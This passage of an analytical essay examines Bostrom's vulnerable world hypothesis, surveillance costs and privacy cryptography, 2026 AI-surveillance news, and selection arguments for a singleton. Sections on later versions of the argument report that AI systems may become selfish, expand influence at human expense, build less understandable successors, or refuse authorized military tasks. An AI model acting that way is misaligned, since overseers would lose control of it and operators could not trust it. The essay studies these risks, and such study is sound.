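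Bostrom mentions a partial version, in which only "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. This would spare most people, but whoever draws up the list would have to find the plotters without the help of tags. A list that included 99 per cent of the plotters would leave 80 unwatched.

### What it would cost

According to Bostrom, if monitoring one person cost about US$140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. The $140 is an assumption about what the price might fall to, and he does not say which measure of GDP he uses. World output is much larger at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, than at market exchange rates. For 8.2 billion people the bill is about $1.15 trillion a year, and on approximate GDP figures for 2025 the claim holds either way:

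| Measure of world GDP | Approximate size | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $117 trillion | 0.98% |
| Purchasing power parity | $205 trillion | 0.56% |

When the paper appeared in 2019, the same price would have been about 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates, so Bostrom was probably using purchasing power parity. Market rates seem the better guide to the cost of cameras, chips and data centres, because countries buy them at world prices, and by that measure the claim only just holds.

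The tag would also cost poor countries a larger share of their output than the average. In a country that produces $700 per person a year, it would cost a fifth. Since the system has to cover every country, richer ones would presumably have to pay for the poorer ones.

An annual price of $140 is about 1.6 cents an hour, which has to cover the device, the transmission, the machine analysis and the officers. Bostrom expects the falling prices of cameras, storage and computing to make this affordable soon. He argues that the system might save money, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. That saving depends on using the system against ordinary crime, a much wider purpose than stopping mass destruction.

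### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that there may not be time to build the system after a specific danger appears. A leading laboratory might publish an article one week, and the next week a blogger might explain how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. The authorities could have days or even hours to respond, but a reliable system of universal surveillance would take many years to build.

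International agreement is no faster. Governments have to explain the problem, answer objections and settle details, and by the time a reluctant country agrees, another may have changed its mind. If nobody can explain the danger without spreading it, the deadline for putting protection in place might pass before the public knows there is a problem.

Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" has dangers even if nobody intends to use it. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the overall risk of totalitarianism if it took the place of a rushed, less well-intentioned one begun in a crisis.

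Keeping the system on standby addresses the problem of delay better than the problem of reliability. A standby system has no record of what people did before someone switched it on, so it could miss a pathogen already stored in a freezer. Its software would have to recognize preparations for a weapon that nobody had yet invented. A government that hardly ever used the system could not easily learn whether it missed one attempt in 800,000 or one in 80. Finding out would require testing it on real people, and frequent testing would mean the system was no longer fully on standby.

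*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a narrower version of the same idea for AI, an "Off Switch" consisting of the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide if governments decide to. The paper recommends that governments build it before there is agreement on using it. Much of the monitoring would concern specialized chips, which are far easier to track than what 8 billion people do with their hands. Barnett and Scher still rate as medium the risk that their preferred scenario would lock in something harmful, such as a lasting authoritarian regime.

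### Structured transparency

Bostrom hopes that good design could reduce the danger of abuse. Under "structured transparency", the system would run only with permission from several independent parties, and each decision-maker would see only the information needed for the decision.

In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, illustrated the principle using the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it. With a perfect dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb, and the owner can hear whether the dog barked. Software can similarly examine data and show humans only the suspicious cases.

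Authorities can even search records without collecting them. Garfinkel gives the example of police who know that one person robbed three banks and want to find out whose phone was near all three. Police would usually collect tens of thousands of phone records and compare them, but researchers showed in 2014 that they could instead obtain only the names that appear in the records from all three locations.

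Such searches use secure multiparty computation. For example, suppose three hospitals want to know their total number of patients with some disease without revealing their individual numbers. Each hospital splits its number into three random-looking pieces that add up to it, keeps one piece and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the pieces it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to the correct total, but no hospital has learned another's number.

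Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, describe five properties that such a system may need. Applied to the freedom tag, they would mean roughly the following:

- Input privacy: the software can analyse the video without its operators being able to watch it.
- Output privacy: an officer who receives an alarm cannot use it to work out other facts about the wearer.
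- Input verification: the officer can check that the feed comes from a genuine tag.
- Output verification: an outside auditor can check that the system ran the approved test.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the rules without the consent of those entitled to a say.

The fourth property addresses an old problem, which Trask and colleagues call recursive oversight. An inspector who has to see private data to check on the police could misuse the data too. Cryptography can let the inspector verify the result without seeing the data. Garfinkel describes a related method that lets an agency prove it followed an approved procedure without publishing details that would help people evade it.

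Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while secure multiparty computation needs less computation but many more messages between the parties. Either would be very hard to apply to billions of continuous video streams on a budget of 1.6 cents an hour each. Analysing the video inside the tag and sending out only alarms might be cheaper and more private.

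Splitting permissions also affects reliability. Suppose three independent bodies must all agree before an officer can act, and each wrongly refuses in one genuine case in 1,000. About 24 of the 8,000 plotters would then escape. If any two of the three could give permission, wrongful refusals would let only about one plotter in 330,000 escape, but two corrupt bodies could then open anyone's feed. Strengthening protection against abuse therefore tends to weaken protection against attack, although a good voting rule makes this tradeoff much less severe.

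The comparison with a bomb-sniffing dog also makes surveillance software look safer than it is. A dog trained on explosives can't detect political leaflets, but an operator can retrain software that looks for bomb-making to look for people organizing a strike. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools are morally neutral and that a malevolent actor could use them to manipulate people in perfect privacy. Most of the protection would therefore come from flow governance. Cryptography can enforce an agreement about who may change the rules, but people have to reach that agreement first. Bostrom says only that there might be "no fundamental barrier" to an effective system that resists misuse, and he treats the chance of achieving one in practice as a separate question.

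### Surveillance in 2026

Governments are already using AI to watch public places. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* reports that Hong Kong's police turned on face recognition in their camera network on 16 November 2026. They have about 5,000 cameras and plan to reach 60,000 by 2028. The police say that the network had already helped solve nearly 2,200 cases between 2024 and the addition of face recognition. Mainland China uses AI surveillance on a much larger scale. In 2024, the European Union banned the police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions.

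Britain's Home Office plans to use live face recognition at transport hubs and public events to enforce immigration law, according to Cotidianul's *Marea Britanie introduce recunoașterea facială în gări și la evenimente publice*. The watch lists could include people who have overstayed a visa, which is a civil matter. In the United States, the main development is the combining of existing records. Epstein (2026) says in *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* that companies including Palantir are assembling Americans' personal data, including precise locations, in huge government databases. He wrote the article for the ACLU of Massachusetts, which campaigns against such surveillance.

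These systems fall far short of the Panopticon. Most of them look for people who are already on a list, and a future mass murderer may not be on one. A face match identifies a person but does not reveal what they are making at home. Fixed cameras also leave gaps. Eurasia Review's *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* explains that finding a person in an image, matching a face and following someone from one camera to another are separate tasks, and that a system that succeeds at the first two may still fail at the third. MOTChallenge, a standard benchmark for tracking, gives people a new identity when they leave the picture and come back. Software that links the wrong sightings can produce a convincing but false record of someone's movements.

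In the closest example of prevention in these reports, Indian police used face recognition to identify and arrest people on their way to protests, according to a Tech Policy Press account cited by Anna (2026) in *The global net*. This was much easier than preventing mass destruction, the task Bostrom sets, because the police knew what event to expect and could miss many people without disaster.

A dispute in the United States has tested who may limit a government's use of AI. Anthropic's terms for its model Claude prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and that it refused. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was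 Unlawful Retaliation*, the department held that private vendors should not dictate how it uses technology it has bought. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The dispute concerned contract terms, not an existing programme of mass surveillance.

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models in national security systems. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. According to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably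 fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down and make an important military operation fail.

That concern resembles the drawback of split permissions, since any party able to block abuse may also block an action that the government considers essential. The case also suggests that a veto resting on a contract is fragile, because the customer can try to replace the supplier. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, similarly objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress has left the public's protection from AI surveillance to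 the choices of private companies. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

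## The argument for suppressing evolutionary competition

Universal surveillance would do little to prevent the harm that the selection argument describes, because that harm involves nothing a freedom officer would recognize as an attack. People buy services, work long hours and invest what they earn. The harm comes from which of them prosper over the long run, so the remedy has to change the terms on which they compete.

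Bostrom does not number his premises, but the argument has six steps:

1. The traits that make life worth living may stop adding to the fitness of whoever has them.
2. In that case, agents without those traits will multiply faster and end up with almost everything.
3. Nobody can reliably keep such agents from arising without freezing society in place.
4. The remaining option is to change the conditions of success so that agents with the valued traits can hold their own.
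5. A local power that does this will fall behind rivals that don't.
6. Therefore only a singleton can do it and last.

The argument depends on its first step, which Bostrom leaves open. He does attack the "Panglossian" confidence that evolution will keep improving things, because the past record is weak evidence for it. Even if life had died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before any creature there could wonder about its origins, the creatures who did wonder would still look back on an unbroken run of success, as humans do.

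### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, which Bostrom calls the "mindless outsourcers", uploads rent mental skills instead of keeping their own. The market begins when researchers learn to isolate a mental module from one upload and connect it to modules from others. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so they earn more, and a few specialize in translating between standards. Eventually an upload may rent an "executive module" that scans its goals and manages its assets. Each purchase makes sense by itself, and uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are choosing a less efficient way to get the same work done.

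Consciousness could disappear from such an economy because it may exist at only one level of organization. A corporation contains conscious people, but hardly anyone thinks that the corporation feels pain, and a surgeon who removes a diseased module from a brain does not wrong the module. An economy made up only of things smaller or larger than a mind might therefore contain nobody. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society". He thinks the catastrophe would be the absence of consciousness, not the replacement of biological humans by machines, since a mind made of silicon matters to him as much as one made of neurons.

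Bostrom acknowledges a weak point in the scenario. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module fitted to it, and both may need a matching executive, so the most efficient bundle might be about the size of a human mind. Economists commonly explain why firms exist, when everyone could trade as individuals, by the cost of making contracts. An upload might likewise do its own arithmetic because requesting an answer would take more resources than working it out. Bostrom replies only that we cannot be confident of this. Human minds may be the best design for human neurons, but software that anyone can copy and connect at high speed faces different constraints.

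In the second, milder scenario, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious but lose their pastimes. Humour, sport, friendship and parenting gave our ancestors some advantage, or came along with traits that did, but nothing guarantees that these activities will remain advantageous.

It is uncertain how bad competition would make the lives of digital minds. Assadi (2023) suggests in *Will humanity choose its future?* that it might produce more joy in work or more fear of underperforming. Either could make digital minds productive, but joy would be much better for them than fear.

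### Could the things people value stop paying?

People spend a great deal on music and holidays, and the few who don't spend this way have not taken over, which seems to count against the first premise. Bostrom answers that humans are in an "evolutionary disequilibrium". Anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate constantly to sperm banks or become an egg donor, but hardly anyone wants offspring in that abstract way. If technology and society stood still, people whose desires fitted the new conditions better would gradually become more common. He gives the example of the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average according to a 1953 study.

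If such a group began as 1 per cent of a population and kept all its children, while everyone else had two per couple, it would be as large as the rest of the population in about three generations. It probably would not keep them all, because children can leave a religion.

Uploads would not have to wait for children to grow up, so Bostrom suggests that their numbers could double in days or less. No economy could grow that fast for long, so a welfare programme that guaranteed every copy an income would quickly go bankrupt. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, where nobody can afford activities that do not pay.

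Bostrom doubts that activities that look useless would be protected by their value as signals. Human wit or dancing may advertise something like health, as a peacock's tail does because only a healthy bird can carry it. But many displays serve to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce by copying. Auditors might also inspect a mind directly and certify its qualities with fewer resources than any performance would take, much as a bank today prefers financial statements to a Rolex as evidence of wealth. Many extravagant displays are also worthless in themselves, and he mentions ceremonies in the American Northwest at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed their wealth.

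Assadi's main historical evidence is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so it could support larger populations, which tended to win fights over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Yet early farmers were worse nourished and more diseased than the people they displaced. On this account, almost nobody would have chosen the change, and nobody could stop it. The case supports the claim that competition can impose a worse way of life, but it gives less support to Bostrom's fear of a permanent loss, since farming societies kept their music and friendships, and their descendants eventually became far richer than any hunter-gatherer.

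Many practices that look disadvantageous survive today. For instance, Assadi suggests that countries harm their own economies by restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He gives two reasons to think such practices may not survive indefinitely. First, most people now live well above subsistence, but income per person cannot grow forever on fixed resources, and population growth may eventually use up the surplus. Second, technology changes so fast that conditions shift before any set of institutions can outcompete the others. If progress slowed, selection would have more time to act.

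These arguments make the second scenario plausible. We can conclude much less from them about consciousness, because nobody knows what it does for the creatures that have it. Competitors could lose consciousness without losing abilities they need if it is an accident of how brains evolved that uses a lot of resources, but not if it comes with any mind capable of planning and monitoring itself.

### How long a majority would last

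Suppose that eudaemonic agents start with r times the resources of their competitors, and that the competitors' resources grow faster by d a year. With continuous growth, the ratio between the two falls as r·e^(−dt), so they are level after

ln(r) / d

years. A majority of 99 to 1 that faces a gap of one percentage point lasts about 460 years. At ten points it lasts 46.

| Starting majority | Gap of 0.1 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 10 points |
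|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 1 | 4,600 years | 460 years | 46 years |
| 1 million to 1 | 13,800 years | 1,380 years | 138 years |
| 1 billion to 1 | 20,700 years | 2,070 years | 207 years |

Starting with a larger majority helps little, because the time it lasts grows only with the logarithm of the starting ratio. A majority of a billion to one lasts only four and a half times as long as one of 99 to 1.

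Modest consumption is enough to create a gap of one percentage point in growth. If an agent earns 5 per cent a year on its resources and spends a fifth of that income on things it enjoys, its resources will grow at 4 per cent. A rival that reinvests everything will grow at 5 per cent. But when the rival catches up after 460 years, the first agent will be about 96 million times richer than when it started.

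Bostrom allows for this by distinguishing two senses of "outcompeted". In the usual sense, the winners take the losers' resources until the losers die out. In the other sense, the losers survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. It is debatable whether "disaster" fits both outcomes, since a flourishing population of unprecedented wealth is very different from extinction, even if it owns only 1 per cent of what exists.

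The calculation also assumes a great deal of growth. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, so no population can grow exponentially forever. Once growth stops, an agent can gain only what another loses. Selection continues if resources still change hands through theft, debt, sale or death. If every agent could keep what it had indefinitely, the shares would stay as they were when growth ended. The second premise therefore depends on how secure property is as well as who is more efficient.

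### Why not prevent such agents from arising?

Advanced technology could probably eliminate random mutation. An upload could repeatedly check that a copy was identical to the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt the instructions of a self-replicating machine so that almost any random change would destroy it.

New types can also arise without copying errors. Modules from different minds may behave unexpectedly when combined, and so may a mind that gains a new ability. Someone can also become a single-minded competitor through growing up or through exposure to a persuasive idea. To rule all this out, a society might have to ban experiments, enhancement and social reorganization. Bostrom calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself.

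A more immediate problem is that some people alive today would surely copy themselves many times if they could, and would give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. He accepts prevention only as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

He may dismiss it a little too quickly. If one dangerous agent in a billion slipped through and grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else, the authorities would have about two thousand years to notice. Imperfect prevention could still work if someone kept correcting its failures. But the delay would be much shorter for uploads that copy themselves in days, and by the time the authorities noticed, they might face a large population of agents with rights.

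### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Bostrom prefers to change the "fitness function", the relationship between an agent's traits and its success. Every society already does this through its laws, customs and institutions. These partly determine which agents count as strong, so he rejects the complaint that changing the function would mean propping up the weak.

Bostrom considers a ban on outsourcing crude, since outsourcing is often the cheapest way to get something done. He would rather tax it and subsidize eudaemonic minds. Outsourcing would then continue where it brought the greatest returns, and the authorities could set the tax high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive. They might still ban the most dangerous types of outsourcing.

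The aim is to protect the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, which does not require eliminating all other agents. Many mindless agents would be harmless or useful. Robots that own property and feel nothing could leave eudaemonic agents better off if they created more wealth than they took.

The tax need not be large. Suppose two kinds of agent in a country hold equal resources, one growing at 5 per cent a year and the other at 4. If the government takes a tenth of the first kind's income and gives it to the second, which reinvests it, both grow at 4.5 per cent and the split stays equal. If the government waits until the first kind holds 99 per cent of everything, a tax of only 0.2 per cent of its income will keep the shares steady, but the second kind will be left with just 1 per cent of the resources.

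Bostrom gives less attention to how a tax collector would tell the two kinds of agent apart. He proposes separate tax codes, which would give every agent a reason to look eudaemonic. Competition would then favour whoever passed the test using the fewest resources, and imitating friendship or conscious enjoyment might take less than having the real thing. His auditors could look inside a mind, but nobody yet knows what would show that it is conscious. A badly designed subsidy might support the mindless agents it was meant to restrain.

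### Would a free market protect them anyway?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that a market would balance enjoyment against growth on its own. It might, since people who value leisure and art can pay for them. Governments do not usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves.

The first is theft. Mindless agents that became immensely powerful might rob the others, or influence governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but they would be less productive, and he expects them to lose on balance. Even perfect enforcement against theft would not cover resources that nobody owns yet, such as other star systems.

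Another is that values change. If eudaemonic agents sometimes abandon their way of life, or have offspring who do, as many agents have to move the other way to replace them. A net loss of one agent in a thousand each year would halve their number in about 690 years, even if the two kinds grew equally fast. Bostrom suggests a partial safeguard that he calls a safety pact. Before modifying its own mind, an upload could give a trusted copy of itself the power to reverse the change.

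His third reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, something that benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. A million people might want such life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so each spends the money on something else and such life dies out. This reason seems weaker than the others, because agents who enjoy their lives get most of the benefit themselves and would go on living that way without being paid. It applies mainly to people who care about a future they will not see.

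Bostrom then raises a difficulty for his own case. Among plants and animals, the less efficient of two competitors for the same resources usually dies out, but intelligent agents can form alliances. A war would probably not set all eudaemonic agents against everyone else, and coalitions would bargain for support. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others scan and adjust their motives, some eudaemonic agents might make a deal with the eventual winners that guaranteed their safety for ever. Bostrom assumes that no weapon kills everyone first, which he admits is a large assumption.

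The concession only partly weakens Bostrom's conclusion, because a permanent alliance that won such a war and enforced basic rules on its members would itself be a kind of singleton. He argues that it would be better to create one directly and avoid the fighting. But the example does show that slower-growing agents could survive a long period without a singleton.

It also relies on unbreakable promises, which may be hard to make. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest based on an imaginary disarmament treaty, in which entrants wrote software to confirm that an object was a nuclear weapon. The code had to look legitimate to expert judges while approving objects that were not weapons, so that a state could get credit for dismantling fakes. The winning program covertly changed how much of the data it analysed, which let an object with very little nuclear material pass. Minds that inspected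 each other's code before forming an alliance would face similar tricks from opponents much cleverer than the contestants.

### Selection among rival powers

The fifth premise extends the argument from good policy to a single world authority. Suppose the country in the tax example has a rival of equal size in which every agent reinvests everything. The rival grows at 5 per cent and the first country at 4.5, so the rival is twice as large after about 140 years and 99 times as large after about 920. The first country cannot both protect the agents it wanted to protect and keep pace with its rival, because if it dropped its tax, its growth would gradually approach 5 per cent only as those agents became a negligible part of it.

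Selection has therefore reappeared among states instead of individuals. Bostrom adds that this could have effects long before any conquest, because a government that expected to fall behind might cut its support for eudaemonic life. A singleton avoids the problem because it has no external competitors.

A smaller country may be able to keep its policy, depending on whether the larger one can coerce it. Assadi describes two conditions that might prevent such coercion without a world government.

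A strong advantage for defence can let a group survive without matching its rivals' growth. The people of the Andaman Islands remained hunter-gatherers while farmers took over the continents, because for a long time no farmers could reach them by sea.

The other condition is strong coordination among independent powers. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved to the next spot every day, and the fishers policed the scheme themselves. States have also agreed to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Preserving eudaemonic life would be harder, because the agreement would have to last indefinitely and a single country that broke it could gain a growing advantage. Bostrom could reply that an agreement strong enough to prevent this would already be a singleton, since his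 definition is broad enough to include some of his critics' alternatives.

### Patient agents

A more direct reply is that valuing good things does not make anyone grow more slowly. Carl Shulman made this argument in 2012 when writing about space colonization, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it the following year. An agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people can first gather resources as fast as any rival, then spend them on happiness later, when no one can take them away.

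Patience reduces d in the formula almost to zero. The agent that spent a fifth of its income on enjoyment would instead save all its income and grow at 5 per cent, like its rival. It would still have to remember what the savings were for. If this reduced its growth rate by one millionth, a majority of 99 to 1 would last about 92 million years, which is ample time for growth to end first. Postponing enjoyment for a few thousand years would be a small sacrifice if billions of good years followed.

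Tomasik's *The Future of Darwinism* (2013) quotes Christiano's stronger claim that "what natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors earn higher returns, and people who care about the politics of the next century will use their influence to shape it instead of trying to win today. So the agents who care most about the distant future should eventually control it.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, agrees that some altruists could remain competitive if they planned far ahead. But he doubts that caring about events a million years away gives them much advantage over corporations or rich people who plan shrewdly for shorter periods. Selfish agents who expected to live for billions of years would be just as patient. He expects altruism to survive as a minority value while competition eliminates many of today's kinder impulses.

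Patience also works only if owners can safely stop competing at some later time, which again requires either a strong defence or reliable agreements. The agents must also keep their values intact throughout the race, which brings back Bostrom's worry about change. The longer they live like their rivals, the more likely it seems that some will forget why they started. The drudgery of the second scenario would still be real during the race, even if it was temporary.

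Patience also doesn't help much against a rival that wants growth for its own sake. Two agents with different uses for the same resources can both gain by agreeing not to waste them, but an agent that values only expansion has no other use for them and gains nothing by slowing down. It would burn a whole star's energy for a slight increase in speed, and an agent that wanted the star for something else would have to do the same or fall behind. The fifth premise may still hold for rivals of this kind, though no one knows how often they would arise.

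The reply therefore considerably weakens the argument but does not defeat it. It shows that valuing good things need not slow an agent down at all. Bostrom needs a further reason to expect agents who cannot wait, who cannot keep their values, or who face rivals that will never stop.

### Does Darwinian competition have to continue?

Tomasik notes that life has often moved away from unrestrained competition. Single cells joined to form organisms whose parts work together, and some ants live in "supercolonies" where workers help unrelated queens. Human tribes became cities and then states. The next step might be a world government, or an AI system that controls the planet. Assadi sees reason for caution about this trend, since no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world state that lasted a million years would cover only a small fraction of the time the Earth can support life.

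Competition could also weaken without anyone suppressing it. Tomasik calls the present an "age of spandrels", using the biologists' term for by-products of evolution that were not themselves useful. Art, science and much of politics spread because they appeal to human minds, and few of them help people have more children. He does not know whether this will last. If resources become scarce again, he expects concern for the powerless to fade.

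Ending competition would not be enough to make the future good, however. A central authority might run detailed simulations of wild animals that reproduce their suffering on a vast scale, or create minds that learn through pain because pain is an effective way to teach them. Tomasik raises this concern, though he is still somewhat more hopeful about a future without Darwinian competition. The concern applies to the sixth step of Bostrom's argument, since a singleton would protect eudaemonic life only if it wanted to.

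### Later versions of the argument

The competitors in Bostrom's scenarios are mostly uploads descended from humans. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. He argued that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. AI systems that pursued their own interests with little regard for humans might therefore be more likely to persist. If they were also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

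*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at human expense, whether or not anyone has bad intentions. For example, an AI system might help engineers build more capable successors that happen to be harder to understand. People would then have less control, even if everyone involved was trying to be helpful.

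This version makes the danger more immediate, because it does not depend on mind uploading or a market in mental modules. Bostrom feared that nobody would be left to enjoy the future, whereas Hendrycks is concerned that humans would no longer direct it, which could happen even if the AI systems led excellent lives. Its weak point is the comparison with wild species. People decide which AI systems to build and copy, so selection may resemble dog breeding more than the evolution of wolves, and breeders generally favour obedience. However, buyers may choose capability and accept the loss of control as a side effect, as the example of the obscure successor shows.

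Assadi's version is more general. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. He argues that it will be hard to avoid unless the world gets a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defence. On the assumption that it is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

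P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If each of these probabilities is 70 per cent, the minimum is about 34 per cent. Anyone who dismisses the possibility must be confident that at least one of the three conditions will exist. Three moderate beliefs can meet this requirement, which Assadi presents as demanding. Someone who gave each condition a 78 per cent chance of appearing, even if the earlier ones had failed, would get a minimum of about 1 per cent. It is difficult to keep the later chances that high after earlier failures, because a world unable to form a government may well be bad at coordination for the same reasons.

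The formula does not give the probability of Bostrom's catastrophe, which also depends on the uncertain first premise, how likely unchecked competition is to eliminate what people value. Assadi leaves open how good an evolutionary future would be. He argues only that fitness and goodness are different properties, so a future shaped by fitness could fall far short of a good one.

He also doubts that anyone could do much about it. The danger is greatest if competition rather than deliberate choice determines the course of history, but then a deliberate attempt to prevent it is also less likely to succeed. Bostrom has a partial answer, because a singleton would have to remove its external rivals only once. But its founders would first have to win or survive the competition they meant to end. Assadi points out that competition can change what the competitors value, so by the time a person or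 machine is strong enough to stop it, the values they choose to preserve may already be the ones that competition produced.

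## Whether the two problems have one solution

A power strong enough to restrain harmful competition could presumably also confiscate bombs, so the two dangers might be treated as one problem. The quickest way to justify this would be to show that harmful selection belongs to one of the four types of vulnerability. The only plausible candidate is Type-2b, in which many people each gain from a slightly damaging act and the damage adds up to a disaster.

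### Is harmful selection a Type-2b vulnerability?

An upload that rents an arithmetic module does no noticeable harm. It becomes slightly more efficient, which puts slightly more pressure on its rivals to do the same, and nobody involved has unusual motives. Drivers in the "worse global warming" case are in much the same position.

One of the Type-2b examples in the 2019 paper works by selection. In "runaway mob", a mob grows by killing anyone it meets who refuses to join. Joining is safer for each person, and those who refuse don't survive to set a different example. Bostrom suggests that a new invention could create this kind of vulnerability by making criminal organizations much easier to expand. In a footnote, he treats adaptations as a species' inventions and finds possible black balls in evolutionary dead ends. Flowering plants that switch to self-fertilization, for example, gain an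 advantage at first but may go extinct as a result.

Whether selection counts as a vulnerability also depends on how bad the result has to be. The upload scenarios satisfy x-VWH, the stricter version of the hypothesis, because they would permanently destroy most of the value the future could have had. They seem not to satisfy the ordinary version, since nobody would have to die in an economy of mindless outsourcers and output would probably rise. The ruined cities are the opposite case, because their destruction could be devastating without being existential.

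The ordinary test leaves some room for argument because Bostrom counts any destructive event "at least as bad as" the death of 15 per cent of humanity. Someone who thinks the loss of all consciousness is worse than that could say that selection passes the test. A person who sees nothing wrong with rented modules would disagree, and counting deaths or dollars could not settle the question.

The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns a world in the semi-anarchic default condition, which includes a wide and recognizably human range of motives. If selection replaced those motives with a single-minded interest in growth, the world would technically have left that condition and so escaped the vulnerability. The definition was evidently not meant to cover this case.

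The most important difference is how the harm responds to a remedy. Suppose a campaign persuades 99.9 per cent of people to give up a damaging practice, and the rest cannot be persuaded. If the practice is burning fuel, the problem is solved, because the remaining 0.1 per cent cannot heat the planet by themselves. If the practice is outsourcing, selection can favour those who continue. If their wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, they will own half of everything after about 690 years.

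An enforced tax works better than persuasion because it slows the growth of agents whether or not it changes their minds. But evading the tax then becomes an advantage, so the agents who are best at it will multiply.

Agreement is also harder to reach. In the global warming case, everyone is worse off if everyone pollutes, so every country has some reason to sign a treaty. But some competitors in the selection argument want only to expand. They lose nothing they care about when humour and friendship disappear, so they would gain nothing from a treaty to protect those things. One part of the selection argument does fit Type-2b well: the case in which a million people all want good lives to continue in the distant future, but each leaves the necessary sacrifices to the others. The rest of the argument describes a problem that has the form of a Type-2b vulnerability but can persist despite remedies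 that would solve an ordinary one.

### Slow harm without a collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" AI risks. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

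Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments busy with their own crises fail to coordinate while regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of the earlier troubles would have ended civilization by itself. The scenario is invented and is not evidence of how likely such a sequence is, but it shows how problems that build up slowly can lead to a sudden collapse.

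A pathogen that one person can release is a decisive risk in this sense, though a human causes it rather than a machine. Harmful selection resembles an accumulative risk in being slow and having many contributors, but it needs neither a trigger nor a collapse. For example, the uploads' economy might become more efficient and stable every year until nobody in it was conscious.

Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each watch one sector, share data, and warn when disruptions approached a critical threshold, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. Such a network would notice blackouts and market crashes, but it could easily mistake harmful selection for success unless it also tracked something like the share of resources held by conscious agents. Nobody knows how to measure that share among digital minds, because nobody knows how to tell which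 of them are conscious.

Her governance proposals follow the same division. She proposes centralized control for decisive risks, similar to the rules against nuclear proliferation, and distributed monitoring for accumulative risks, with the two combined in tiers. Selection does not fit neatly into either tier. Many separate observers could detect it, but if the fifth premise of the selection argument is right, separate governments could not act on what they saw without falling behind.

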